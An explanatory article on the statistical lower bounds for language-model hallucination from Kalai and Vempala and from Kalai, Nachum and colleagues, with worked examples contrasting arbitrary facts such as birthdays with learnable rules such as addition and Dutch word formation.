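# Arbitrary facts and systematic knowledge: which errors the statistical hallucination bounds cover

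## What do the hallucination bounds say, and about which facts?

Language models, the programs that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce plausible but false statements, such as a wrong date of birth or the title of a book that nobody wrote. Researchers call these hallucinations. One of many explanations for them is a mathematical proof. Kalai and Vempala (2024) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model which fits its training text well, in a sense the proof defines precisely, must produce falsehoods at some minimum rate, even if the training text contains none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a more general inequality in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and recovered the earlier result as a special case.

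The 2024 bound sets a minimum hallucination rate for arbitrary facts only. A stranger's birthday is an arbitrary fact because no amount of other text would let anyone work it out. The sum of two numbers is a systematic fact because anyone who has learned to add can work it out without having seen that sum before. Both papers are explicit that the bound is restricted to arbitrary facts, though headlines about "inevitable" hallucination tend to omit this.

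According to Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, *Nature* has since published the 2025 paper under the title *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, with an emphasis on how developers test and grade models after the first stage of training. The formulas below come from the September 2025 text.

### Language models and calibration

In statistical terms, a language model is a probability distribution over text. It assigns a probability to every possible string of words, and the probabilities add up to one. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it, so a program that predicts the next word can also write documents, one word at a time.

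Developers build such a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its distribution is close to the one that the training text came from. The usual measure of closeness is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x. The loss is high if the model gives low probability to text that does occur. Pretraining produces a base model, the kind of model that the bounds are about. In the second stage, post-training, developers train the base model further, often to make its answers more helpful or accurate.

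Both results rest on a property called calibration, which the statistician A. P. Dawid introduced in 1982 with the example of a weather forecaster. She is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for her other forecasts. This is a modest demand, because a forecaster can meet it by giving the yearly average chance of rain every day, even though those forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

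Calibration can be defined for a language model's statements much as it is for forecasts of rain. Suppose we group the statements a model can produce by how probable the model makes them. The model is calibrated if each group makes up the same share of its output as of the text from which the training data came. Kalai and Vempala define miscalibration as the total mismatch over all the groups. The 2025 paper uses a single threshold and considers only the outputs to which the model gives a higher probability. Its miscalibration, δ, is the gap between the total probability of those outputs under the model and their total probability in the training distribution.

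A base model should end pretraining with δ close to zero if it is flexible enough to scale the probabilities of all outputs above the line by a common factor. If the model gave those outputs too much total probability, scaling them down would reduce the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. In fact, δ equals the steepness of the loss with respect to that factor. OpenAI's measurements provide some practical evidence, as GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less well calibrated after it. But choosing among four options is a much narrower task than writing free text, and Kalai and Vempala note that their theorem uses calibration for free text.

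### The singleton rate and the 2024 bound

However large the training text is, it leaves some facts out. The missing mass is the probability that the next fact drawn from the same source is missing from the training text. Nobody can observe this quantity directly, but we can estimate it by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data and dividing by the number of training examples. This method goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The result is called the singleton rate, sr (Kalai and Vempala call it the monofact estimate). With n independent examples, it is very likely to fall within roughly 1/√n of the missing mass, whatever the distribution.

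The singleton rate is calculated over statements rather than people. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 birthday statements, of which 800 concern twenty celebrities and 200 concern 200 private people, one statement each. The singleton rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%, although more than nine in ten of the people in the corpus appear only once. On this estimate, about one in five further birthday statements from the same source would be about someone new.

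Now consider a calibrated model of this corpus. About a fifth of its birthday statements will have to go to people whose birthdays were not in the data, since that is the share such people have in the source. For each of them there are 365 candidate dates and nothing to favour any one, so nearly all of these statements will be false. That is the idea behind the 2024 result, which in simplified form reads:

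hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − small terms

One of the small terms depends on the ratio of true to false statements of the same type, which is tiny for things like birthdays or citations. The other shrinks as the training set grows. The inequality holds for any learning algorithm, with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training set, so a better architecture cannot avoid it. It requires a regularity condition, roughly that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others.

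Kalai and Vempala prove this for an idealised world: documents are independent, each contains at most one fact, all the facts are true, and there is no prompt to mislead the model. Idealisation is a reasonable choice for a lower bound, because bad data cannot be the cause of errors that arise even under these conditions. They expect reality to be worse in most respects, but concede that it might be better in some. For instance, documents with several facts might make hallucination less likely, in which case the bound would not carry over.

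The bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model that memorises every fact in its training data, spreads the remaining probability evenly over all unseen statements, and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate. A model can avoid hallucination altogether by only repeating statements from an error-free corpus, but then it is not calibrated. In the birthday example, such a model puts all its probability on facts that make up about 80% of the source, so its miscalibration is about 20% and the right-hand side of the inequality falls to zero.

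Kalai and colleagues use a singleton rate of 20% for birthdays, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that half of all posts about who ate what for lunch, and where, might occur only once. Both numbers are illustrative suppositions, so they don't show how large singleton rates are in practice. The bound applies separately to each type of fact, so a high rate for lunches implies nothing about capital cities.

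### The 2025 inequality

The later result starts from a different question. Instead of counting facts, it asks how well one could sort a model's possible outputs into valid and invalid ones, and it shows that a model which does badly as a sorter must also do badly as a writer:

err ≥ 2 × (validity classification error) − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

The left-hand side, err, is the probability that the model's response to a prompt c is wrong, where prompts come from a fixed distribution. V_c is the set of valid responses to c, and E_c is the set of plausible but wrong ones. So max|V_c| is the largest number of valid responses that any prompt has, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of plausible but wrong responses.

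The validity classification error is the share of a test set that gets the wrong label when the model is used as a classifier. Half of the test set is valid examples from the training distribution, and half is errors picked at random. The classifier labels a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/min|E_c|, and invalid otherwise. The definition of δ uses the same threshold.

For birthdays, if "I don't know" (IDK) counts as a valid response, each prompt has two valid responses and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. With a classification error of 10% and a δ of 1%, at least about 18.5% of the model's responses would be wrong. For facts on which no classifier could do better than chance, the classification error approaches one half and the lower bound on err approaches 100%.

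Nothing in this inequality refers to arbitrary facts. It holds for any base model and any training distribution without errors. What changes from one subject to another is the classification error. For arbitrary facts it has to be large wherever the training data are silent, and from this Kalai and colleagues derive a version of the 2024 bound that allows for prompts and IDK answers. They count a prompt as a singleton if exactly one of the N training examples gives it an answer other than IDK. With a probability of at least 99%,

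err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term on the right shrinks as the number of examples grows. It is about 0.9 for ten thousand examples, which makes the bound almost uninformative, and 0.12 for a million. For a billion it is 0.005 and hardly matters.

For sums, by contrast, a classifier that has learned to add has zero classification error, so the right-hand side of the inequality is zero or negative. The inequality then gives no information, since an error rate cannot be below zero anyway.

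### Where the singleton bound applies

Whether the singleton bound is informative therefore depends on whether a fact is arbitrary and how often facts like it occur in the training text.

| | Seen once | Seen often |
|---|---|---|
| **Arbitrary** | A private person's birthday, in one obituary. The singleton bound applies. | Einstein's birthday. No lower bound. |
| **Systematic** | One particular sum, such as 482,913 + 307,158 = 790,071. No lower bound. | 2 + 2 = 4. No lower bound. |

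Facts that appear once matter to the bound because their number indicates how many similar facts do not appear at all, and a calibrated model goes wrong on those. For the top left cell, this means the bound does not imply that a model will get the birthday in the obituary wrong. The memorising model described above gets every such birthday right.

Einstein's birthday is as arbitrary as anyone else's, because no rule predicts it. But it appears so often that a large training set almost certainly contains it, and it adds nothing to the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues say that large models rarely err on such facts, and Duke University Libraries' *It's 2026. Why Are LLMs Still Hallucinating?* (2026) gives a similar example, that Lima is the capital of Peru.

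Of the four examples, the six-digit sum best shows that a high singleton rate isn't enough for the bound to apply. There are some 810 billion ways to pair two six-digit numbers, so most sums that occur in a corpus will probably occur only once, and counting them would give a singleton rate near 100%. The bound still doesn't apply, because it assumes that unseen statements can't be decided from the training data, and the rule for addition decides every sum. Kalai and Vempala make the same point with the inequality 572 < 120523 and conclude that there is "no statistical reason" for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts. They add that many people would call such mistakes reasoning or arithmetic errors rather than hallucinations.

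A model may still be wrong often in the three cells without a lower bound. A base model that got every sum wrong would contradict neither theorem. In the top left cell, both papers limit the claim to calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system combining a question-answer database with a calculator, and answering IDK to everything else, never hallucinates but is badly calibrated as a model of text. Vempala's summary for Georgia Tech, that "hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset", is looser than the theorem. Post-training can reduce calibration and hallucination together, and the 2024 paper presents the bound partly as a reason to do so.

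### Errors with other causes

Kalai and colleagues list four other sources of error, any of which can cause wrong answers to questions that the singleton bound doesn't cover. Some models cannot represent the rule a question requires, and some questions are too hard for any computer to answer in a feasible time. The other two sources relate more to the data.

A model may get a systematic fact wrong because the prompt is unlike anything in its training text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The answer follows from the meaning of "pound", but the wording may be rare in the training data, and some models may get it wrong. The training text may also contain errors. Both theorems assume that it doesn't, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates where the assumption fails. Duke University Libraries mentions the claim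 that the Apollo moon landing was a hoax, which a model may repeat if it appears often enough. Frequent repetition helps a model get Einstein's birthday right, but it makes this kind of error more likely. Post-training removes some of these errors, in particular common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

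## What makes a fact arbitrary in the mathematics?

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication year of the novel *The Shining* as an example of an arbitrary fact. No rule makes it 1977, so a model can only learn it from text that mentions it. A proof requires this idea to be stated as a condition on probabilities, and both hallucination papers do so by treating the facts as random. In their setup, one random draw settles what is true, and a second then produces the training examples. The facts are arbitrary if the examples give little or no information about the true statements they leave out.

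On this approach, arbitrariness is a property of the draw, not of any single fact. Once a stranger's birthday has been drawn, it is as definite as the sum of two numbers. But someone who had read all the training data and knew exactly how the draw worked still could not tell which of the 365 dates was right.

### Sparsity and regularity in the 2024 paper

Kalai and Vempala start from a large, finite set of plausible statements of one type, such as who ate what for lunch. They randomly draw a probability distribution over these statements, which describes how often each one appears in the source of the training text. Statements with a probability above zero count as true, and the rest count as false. The learning algorithm receives n independent samples from this distribution as training data, but not the distribution itself.

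A statement is therefore true in this setting if the source could produce it, whatever the statement means. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, stress that the framework has no semantic notion of truth. Kalai and Vempala chose this definition to keep the notation simple and write that a separate definition of truth would not change the results.

They then restrict the draw by requiring sparsity, which means that false statements must far outnumber true ones. Whatever the draw produces, there must be at most e^−s true statements for each false one, where s depends on the type of fact. For birthdays in a fixed format, each person has one true statement and 364 false ones, so e^−s is 1/364 and s is about 5.9. The exponential notation suits statements with more parts, such as citations, because each extra detail multiplies the number of ways to be wrong.

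Sparsity makes lucky guesses rare, but only if the training data give no help in choosing what to guess. That is what regularity adds. A draw has regular facts if, whatever the training data turn out to be, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given those data. Few real subjects are so symmetrical, so Kalai and Vempala also define a looser condition with a parameter r, which is at least 1. A draw has r-regular facts if every unseen statement y satisfies

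Pr[y is true | training data] ≤ r × (expected number of true unseen statements) / (number of unseen statements)

The fraction on the right is the average chance that an unseen statement is true, so r limits how far the most likely one can be above that average. If r = 1, none can exceed the average, so all must equal it. With a larger r, some unseen statements may be certainly false, because the condition sets no minimum.

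A parallel condition, regular probabilities, concerns how common the unseen statements are. Two statements might be equally likely to be true, but one would appear much more often than the other if it were true. The condition requires that no unseen statement have an expected share of the source's text more than r times the average share.

Under sparsity and both kinds of r-regularity, Corollary 3 of the paper gives the following bound for any learning algorithm, with a probability of at least 1 − γ:

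hallucination rate ≥ sr − miscalibration − 3re^−s/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ)/n)

The last term allows for the error in estimating the missing mass from the singleton rate. The term before it is the penalty for lucky guesses and uneven probabilities. This term doubles if r doubles and grows quickly as γ shrinks. With r = 1 and a 1% chance of failure, this term is 300e^−s.

For birthdays, the ratio of true to false statements is only 1/364, but the penalty at a 1% chance of failure is 300/364, or about 0.82. The bound is therefore empty for a corpus with a singleton rate of 20%. If we accept a 10% chance of failure, the penalty falls to about 0.08 and the bound on a calibrated model's hallucination rate is about 0.12, given a large corpus. The penalty is smaller for statements with more parts. If there are 100 dishes and 1,000 restaurants, each lunch has one true description and 99,999 false ones, and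 the penalty at a 1% chance of failure is 0.003.

Without regular probabilities the penalty is n times larger, at 3rne^−s/γ, and the bound is useful only if s is well above ln n. More training data would then weaken the bound, but Das and Srivastava prove that no corpus, however large, would eliminate hallucination. Their bound assumes sparsity and regular facts but not regular probabilities, and it does not weaken as n grows. It depends on innovation, their term for the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. The training data in this setting contain no falsehoods, so any model that hallucinates also innovates. Das and Srivastava show that the converse holds with high probability.

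### Power laws and lunches

One of Kalai and Vempala's two examples of draws that meet their conditions is the permuted power law. A fixed number of true statements are drawn at random from all the plausible ones and put in random order, and the i-th statement gets a probability proportional to i^−k. If k = 0, all true statements are equally common. If k = 1, the first is twice as common as the second and a thousand times as common as the thousandth.

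This draw has r = 1 for any k. A corpus may well show that the source contains many rare statements that have not turned up yet, but it contains no clue about which ones, because the order is random and unrelated to what the statements say. Regularity therefore allows some facts to be famous and others obscure. It only rules out clues about the facts that the corpus omits.

In the other example, the lunches, one food and one place are drawn at random for each person and date, and all the resulting true statements are equally common. Suppose the corpus contains the statement that Alice had soup at a particular café on Tuesday. Every other statement about Alice's lunch that day is unseen and now certainly false, while statements about people and dates the corpus doesn't cover keep their original chance of being true. The likeliest unseen statement is now likelier than the average one, so r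 is above 1.

How far r is above 1 depends on how much the corpus covers. With 100 dishes and 1,000 restaurants, each statement about an unreported lunch has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true. If the corpus reports half of all lunches, about half of the unseen statements are impossible, so the average chance is about 1 in 200,000 and r is about 2. If the corpus reports every lunch but one, nearly all unseen statements are impossible and r is about as large as the total number of lunches. This explains why Kalai and Vempala state that r in the example is at most the number of people times the number of dates.

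Read literally, that limit would make the bound useless, because the definition requires the inequality to hold for every possible corpus, and with 1,000 people and 365 dates the penalty term would be over 1,000. But Kalai and Vempala note that the condition could instead hold with high probability over the training data, in which case r need only reflect the corpora that are likely to arise.

Negative correlations like these do little harm to the argument. A learner can use them to avoid statements that contradict its corpus, but not to infer what someone ate at an unreported lunch. The bound would weaken if the data made some unseen statement likely to be true, and the ceiling on r limits that.

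### One random answer for each prompt

Kalai and colleagues replace this general setting with a simpler and stricter one that allows prompts and IDK answers. For each prompt c, their definition of arbitrary facts fixes how often the prompt comes up, a set R_c of possible answers, and a probability α_c that the source answers the prompt. The correct answer a_c is then drawn uniformly at random from R_c, independently of the answers to all other prompts. In the training text, prompt c gets the answer a_c with probability α_c, and IDK otherwise. Both responses are valid, and all other members of R_c are errors.

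For a prompt that asks for a birthday, R_c contains 365 dates. Uniformity means that no date is more likely than any other, and independence means that knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict anyone else's. Twins would violate independence, and sums violate it much more, because a rule that can be learned from some sums gives the answers to the others. VC dimension measures how much data learning may need, and Kalai and colleagues present their definition as a simple case in which it is high.

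The definition doesn't restrict how often each prompt comes up, so Einstein's birthday fits it as well as a private person's. It assumes there is only one way to write each answer. Kalai and colleagues expect that hallucinations may be even more frequent if an answer can be written in several ways.

The probability α_c allows the training text to include IDK responses. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reject the natural conjecture that a corpus with no errors and many such responses would cure most hallucinations. A calibrated model learns to output IDK about as often as its source does, but the source can answer many prompts that the model has never seen answered.

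Theorem 2 of the 2025 paper gives a lower and an upper bound for facts of this kind. The lower bound is the inequality already given for prompts with IDK answers:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The upper bound says how well an algorithm can do. There is an efficient algorithm whose output is perfectly calibrated, so that δ = 0, and for which, with the same probability of at least 99%,

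err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

No regularity parameter appears in either formula, because the definition already excludes favoured answers.

### Drawing the answers after training

The proof of the lower bound depends on changing the order of events. In the definition, the answers come first, then the training examples and then the model. If the training examples never give a person's birthday, that date has no influence on the model, because the other dates are independent of it. All the probabilities would be the same if the date were picked at random after training, so we can assume in the proof that it was. Kalai and colleagues call this the "key trick".

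Once the model is fixed, so are its labels in the validity test. For our unseen person, the classifier made from the model has therefore labelled each of the 365 dates before the true one is drawn at random.

If the classifier labels 1 March as invalid, it is wrong when 1 March is the true date, which has probability 1/365. True statements make up half of the test, so this label adds ½ × 1/365 to the expected error. If it labels 1 March as valid, it is wrong when 1 March is a false date and the test uses it as the random error. The probability of that is 364/365 × 1/364, which is also 1/365, and errors make up the other half of the test, so this label adds the same amount. The total over all 365 dates is therefore one half whatever the labels are, and the classifier does no better than chance on this person.

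The general inequality of the 2025 paper doubles the classification error, so each unseen birthday adds its full weight to the lower bound on err. A prompt's weight is how often the source answers it, and the total weight of the prompts without an answer in the training data is the missing mass. The singleton rate estimates the missing mass, and subtracting the other terms of the general inequality gives the lower bound.

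The argument uses each assumption for a different purpose. Independence between prompts allows the proof to postpone the draw. Uniformity makes the expected error the same for either label. Estimating the missing mass requires the training examples to be independent samples, and δ comes from the general inequality that links classification to generation.

Kalai and colleagues turn this average into a guarantee that holds with 99% probability by using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to stray from its average, provided that none of them is too large. The proof therefore relies on independence between prompts a second time. The size condition is met because a prompt that makes up a large share of the source will almost certainly have an answer in the training data, and so won't be among the unseen ones. With 100 million examples, this applies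 to any birthday that makes up more than about one in four million of them.

In their 2024 proof, Kalai and Vempala reverse the order of events more generally. They imagine drawing the training data first and then drawing the true distribution from the posterior, which gives the probability of each candidate given the data. Each combination of facts and data has the same probability in either order. But in the second order the model is fixed before the facts are, because the algorithm only uses the data. Regularity is a condition on the posterior, which is why its definition has to hold "given the training data".

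The rest of the 2024 argument concerns how much of the model's output goes to unseen statements and how many of those are true. If the model is calibrated, this share should be about the missing mass. It can fall short, because calibration only constrains the total for each group of statements to which the model gives equal probability. A group that mixes seen and unseen statements can have the right total even if its unseen members get too little. Regular probabilities keep this shortfall small, since no unseen statement can have a large expected share of the source. Some of the unseen statements that the model produces will be true by luck, but sparsity and regular facts keep their expected share below re^−s, however the model chooses its statements.

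The expected shortfall is also at most re^−s, so the two corrections together average at most 2re^−s. Kalai and Vempala then apply Markov's inequality, under which a nonnegative quantity exceeds t times its average with probability at most 1/t. They assign two thirds of γ to this step, so the penalty is 2re^−s divided by 2γ/3, or 3re^−s/γ. The remaining third covers the estimate of the missing mass.

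Markov's inequality doesn't require the facts to be independent of one another, so the 2024 theorem can cover the lunch facts, even though one being true rules out the others. But its bound includes a penalty that grows in proportion to 1/γ. The 2025 theorem requires independence, which makes the term that depends on the number of wrong answers much smaller. For birthdays, at a 1% chance of failure, that term is 2/364, or about 0.005, compared with 0.82 in the 2024 theorem.

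### A hundred million birthdays

Suppose that a corpus contains N = 100 million birthday statements and has a singleton rate of 0.2, so that 20 million people appear in it exactly once. Each person has 364 wrong dates. The lower bound starts from 0.2 and subtracts 2/364, which is 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, so the finite-sample term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146. This leaves

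err ≥ 0.180 − δ

For the upper bound, sr/365 is 0.0005 and 13/√N is 0.0013, so some perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at most 0.201. The lowest possible error rate for a perfectly calibrated model on these birthdays is therefore between about 18% and 20%, except in the unlikely cases in which the theorem's bounds fail.

The table gives the same calculation for other sizes of corpus, with the singleton rate at 0.2 throughout and δ = 0.

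| Training examples | Finite-sample term | Lower bound on err | Upper bound for the best calibrated learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | none | 0.611 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.201 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 | 0.200 |

At N = 1,000 the finite-sample term is 2.42, so the lower bound would be negative, and therefore uninformative, even if every statement in the corpus were a singleton. With a singleton rate of 0.2, the bound rises above zero only at about 330,000 examples.

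This is a weakness of the guarantee, and it doesn't mean that models trained on small corpora are more accurate. On average, the missing mass differs from the singleton rate by at most 1/N, which is 0.001 for a thousand examples, so a calibrated model trained on that many should still be wrong about a fifth of the time. Some of the weakness arises because Kalai and colleagues combine two error terms into one simple, looser formula. At 100 million examples, the original terms add up to about 0.005, and using them would raise the lower bound from 0.180 to about 0.190. But at N = 1,000 they add up to about 0.93, so the bound would still guarantee nothing.

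### The learner that memorises or guesses

The upper bound comes from a simple algorithm that memorises every answer in the training data. On prompts with an answer there, it reproduces the source's behaviour exactly, including how often the source abstains. On any other prompt, it outputs IDK with the correct probability, 1 − α_c, and otherwise picks a possible answer at random. This requires α_c for prompts the algorithm has never seen answered, which no real system would have, but the definition treats these probabilities as given.

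The learner is never wrong on a birthday it has memorised. When it names a date for any other birthday, it is wrong 364 times out of 365. Its error rate is therefore 364/365 of the missing mass, which is why the upper bound subtracts the small term sr/(max|E_c| + 1). The 13/√N term allows for the difference between the missing mass and the singleton rate.

The learner is also perfectly calibrated. On memorised prompts its probabilities equal the source's, so no gap can arise. For a person absent from its training data, it gives all 365 dates the same probability, so for any threshold, either all of the dates lie above it or none do. The source puts its whole probability of α_c on one date and the learner spreads the same amount over all 365, so their totals agree in both cases. Calibration compares only these totals, so it doesn't require the learner to identify the correct date.

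Together, the two bounds show that the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve on arbitrary facts. The lower bound alone would leave open whether calibrated models must err much more often than this. The memorise-or-guess learner shows that they need not, because it is calibrated and its error rate is at most the singleton rate, apart from the small terms.

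The memorising model in the 2024 paper is cruder than the 2025 learner. It gives equal probability to every statement it has seen, so it would generate Einstein's birthday no more often than that of someone with a single obituary. Kalai and Vempala say it is neither efficient nor a good language model, but it is nearly calibrated.

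## Why can a rule be learned from examples seen only once?

Unlike birthdays, the sums in a corpus provide information about sums that don't appear in it. The singleton rate doesn't reflect this difference, because it depends on how often prompts occur, not on how their answers are related.

### A hundred million sums

Suppose a corpus contains N = 100 million sums of two random whole numbers below one million, each with its correct answer. There are a trillion (10^12) such pairs, so the corpus covers about one in ten thousand. About 99.99% of the sums in the corpus therefore occur only once, which is a singleton rate of about 0.9999.

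Now imagine a second corpus with the same prompts but no rule. For each pair, a random draw picks the answer from the 1,999,999 values that a sum of two numbers below one million can take, so the answer to 2 + 2 might be 1,306,552. The singleton rate is still 0.9999, and each prompt still has one correct answer. But the answers are now arbitrary facts, and Theorem 2 of the 2025 paper applies. With nearly two million wrong answers for each prompt, the term 2/min|E_c| is about one in a million. The finite-sample term is 0.0146, as it was for a hundred million birthdays. This leaves

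err ≥ 0.9999 − 0.000001 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.985 − δ

A calibrated model of the second corpus is therefore almost always wrong. If the corpus leaves out a pair, the model's chance of guessing the answer is about one in two million.

A learner that has worked out the rule for addition from the first corpus gives probability 1 to the correct answer for every prompt, including the 99.99% of pairs missing from the corpus, so it makes no errors. It is also perfectly calibrated, because its distribution over answers is the same as the source's. The bound of 0.985 therefore cannot apply to the first corpus.

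The memorise-or-guess learner used to prove the upper bound in Theorem 2 would also be calibrated on the first corpus, yet it would get 99.99% of new sums wrong. So a model can be calibrated without learning addition. Cross-entropy loss, however, is lower for the learner that has the rule. On new sums its loss is zero, while the guesser's is ln 1,999,999, or about 14.5, on nearly every prompt.

### Which assumption fails

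Addition has as many wrong answers for each right one as the random table does. Each pair has one true statement and 1,999,998 false ones, so e^−s is about one in two million and s is about 14.5. Sums are much sparser than birthdays, for which s is about 5.9. The sparsity assumption of the 2024 paper therefore holds for both corpora.

The two cases differ in regularity, the requirement that, given the training data, no unseen statement be much likelier to be true than the average one. In the random table, all statements about missing pairs have the same chance of being true. Statements that contradict an answer in the corpus are certainly false, but they make up only about one in ten thousand of the unseen statements, so r, the ratio of the highest chance to the average, is about 1.0001. For someone who knows how to add, each unseen statement is either certainly true or certainly false. The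 average chance is still about one in two million, but the likeliest statement has a chance of 1, so r is about two million, which is also the value of e^s.

The 2024 bound subtracts a penalty for lucky guesses of 3re^−s/γ, where γ is the chance of failure we accept. For addition, re^−s = 1, so the penalty is 3/γ, which is 300 when γ is 1% and at least 3 for any γ. Since the singleton rate cannot exceed 1, the lower bound on the hallucination rate is negative. For the random table, the penalty is 0.00015 and the lower bound is about 0.999, less any miscalibration.

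The proof of Theorem 2 relies on postponing the draw of the unseen answers until after training. This step fails for the first corpus because the rule that determines those answers also produced the training data.

If the first draw could only produce the addition table, r would be two million before the model saw any data. Usually, though, a learner doesn't know in advance which rule generated the answers and has to find out from the examples. Whether 100 million examples are enough depends on how many candidate rules there are.

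### How many examples a rule needs

Learning theorists measure the variety of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1971. It is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Kalai and colleagues say it characterises how many examples a learner needs in the worst case. If a family can label a set of examples in every possible way, knowing some of the labels does not help a learner predict the rest.

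Suppose a family of classifiers has one for every possible table of birthdays, and each classifier labels a statement valid if it matches its table and invalid otherwise. If we choose one statement each about Ann, Ben and Cleo, there are eight ways to label the three statements. Some table produces each of these labelings, since a table can give each person the stated date or a different one. The same holds for any number of people. But if we add a second date for Ann, no table makes both of her dates valid. So the VC dimension of the family equals the number of people. In general, for a table of arbitrary answers it is the number of prompts, which is a trillion for our pairs of numbers.

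Learning such a table requires seeing most of its entries. Covering 99% of the trillion pairs would take about 4.6 trillion random examples, because many would repeat earlier ones.

Now suppose the learner considers only rules that a program of 1,000 bits can express in some fixed programming language. That is about 125 characters, which is enough for addition. A Python function can add two whole numbers by repeated carrying, without using the plus sign, in fewer than 50 characters. There are 2^1000 programs of this length, or about 10^301. A family of classifiers needs at least 2^d members to label d examples in every possible way, so the VC dimension of this family is at most 1,000.

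The learner can then proceed by elimination. Call a program bad if it gives the wrong answer for more than 1% of pairs. A bad program gets one random training sum right with probability below 0.99, and n independent sums right with probability below 0.99^n. For n = 70,000 this is less than 10^−305. Multiplying by the number of programs shows that the chance of even one bad program agreeing with the whole corpus is less than 10^−4. The learner can therefore choose any program that agrees with the whole corpus, and at least one exists because addition itself is among the candidates.

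This argument works for any finite family H of candidate rules that includes the true one. With a probability of at least 1 − γ, all the rules that fit n examples have an error rate of at most ε if

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/γ)) / ε

With |H| = 2^1000, γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the numerator is 693.1 + 4.6 and n is about 70,000. With 100 million examples, the same formula guarantees an error rate of at most about seven in a million.

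Learning the rule doesn't require any example to occur twice. In a corpus of 70,000 random sums, the chance that any pair comes up more than once is about 0.25%, so the singleton rate is almost certainly 100%. A repeated sum would eliminate no programs beyond those its first occurrence had eliminated. Each sum tests every program in the family, and what we learn from it applies to all pairs, whereas an example from the random table settles only one entry.

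The range of the numbers doesn't appear in the formula either. Numbers below a billion form a million times as many pairs, so the arbitrary table would need a million times as many examples, while the family of 1,000-bit programs would still need about 70,000.

| | Random table | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| False statements for each true one | about 2 million | about 2 million |
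| Regularity r, given the corpus | about 1.0001 | about 2 million, once the rule is known |
| Penalty in the 2024 bound, at a 1% chance of failure | 0.00015 | 300 |
| Lower bound on err from Theorem 2 | 0.985 − δ | does not apply |
| VC dimension of the family of candidates | 1 trillion | at most 1,000 |
| Random examples needed for an error rate of 1% | 4.6 trillion | about 70,000 |

VC dimension is a property of a family of candidates, not of a fact. A learner that treats every table as equally likely learns nothing about missing sums from the sums it has seen, even if the true table is the addition table, so for that learner sums are as arbitrary as birthdays. A preference for short rules makes addition learnable from so little data, and the calculation assumes that the learner has this preference.

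The guarantee is also limited to new sums from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't apply to numbers longer than any in the corpus. It allows a small share of errors too. A program that adds correctly except when the first number is 777,777 is wrong for only one pair in a million, and would probably match all 70,000 examples. In a corpus of 100 million sums, that number would come first about a hundred times, and those examples would rule the program out.

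The most important limit is that the formula does not account for how much computation is needed to find the rule. It shows that the data contain enough information to identify the rule, but nobody can test 10^301 programs one by one, and for some rules no feasible method is known. The formula also does not show that pretraining, which reduces the loss in small steps, ends at the rule rather than at a memorised table.

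### Words that occur only once

Grammar is a natural example of a subject with both a high singleton rate and a rule. Linguists have long used this rate to study how languages form new words. Some patterns are productive, meaning that speakers still use them to make new words, like the -ness that English speakers can add to almost any adjective. Others are closed, like the -th in "warmth" and "strength".

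The linguist Harald Baayen's *Corpus linguistics in morphology* defines the potential productivity of an affix (a prefix or suffix) as the number of words with that affix that occur only once in a corpus, divided by the total number of occurrences of words with that affix. This is the singleton rate for words with the affix, so it estimates how likely the next such word is to be new to the corpus.

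His main example is a pair of Dutch affixes. The suffix -ster makes nouns for women who do something, as in *verpleegster*, a female nurse, and the prefix ver- makes verbs. In a corpus of 42 million words, Baayen counted 985 different words with ver-, of which 274 occurred only once, and 370 with -ster, of which 161 occurred only once. Both counts are higher for ver-, yet Dutch speakers find it easy to think of new words with -ster and very hard to think of new ones with ver-. The ratio is consistent with this, at 0.031 for -ster and 0.001 for ver-, whose words are much more common overall. Hay and Baayen (2001), in *Parsing and Productivity*, call it a common observation that an affix's productivity isn't simply related to the number of different words that contain it or to their total frequency.

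Baayen also tested the measure by giving people five minutes to produce as many words with a given affix as they could. As the ratio predicted, they came up with many more new words for -ster than for ver-. They also came up with more new words for -ster than for -er, the ordinary Dutch suffix for people who do something. More words end in -er, but speakers have already used it with most of the verbs that allow it.

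About 3% of the -ster words produced by a calibrated model of Dutch would have to be words that its training data don't contain. If the model were producing unseen birthdays instead, nearly all of them would be false. But a speaker makes a new -ster word by adding the suffix to a verb, and a model that has learned the pattern can do the same. A high singleton rate for -ster words therefore predicts new valid words and doesn't imply errors.

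Baayen cautions that words occurring only once are not necessarily new, and some have been part of the language for centuries. He also doubts that a sharp line separates productive from unproductive patterns, and treats productivity as a matter of degree.

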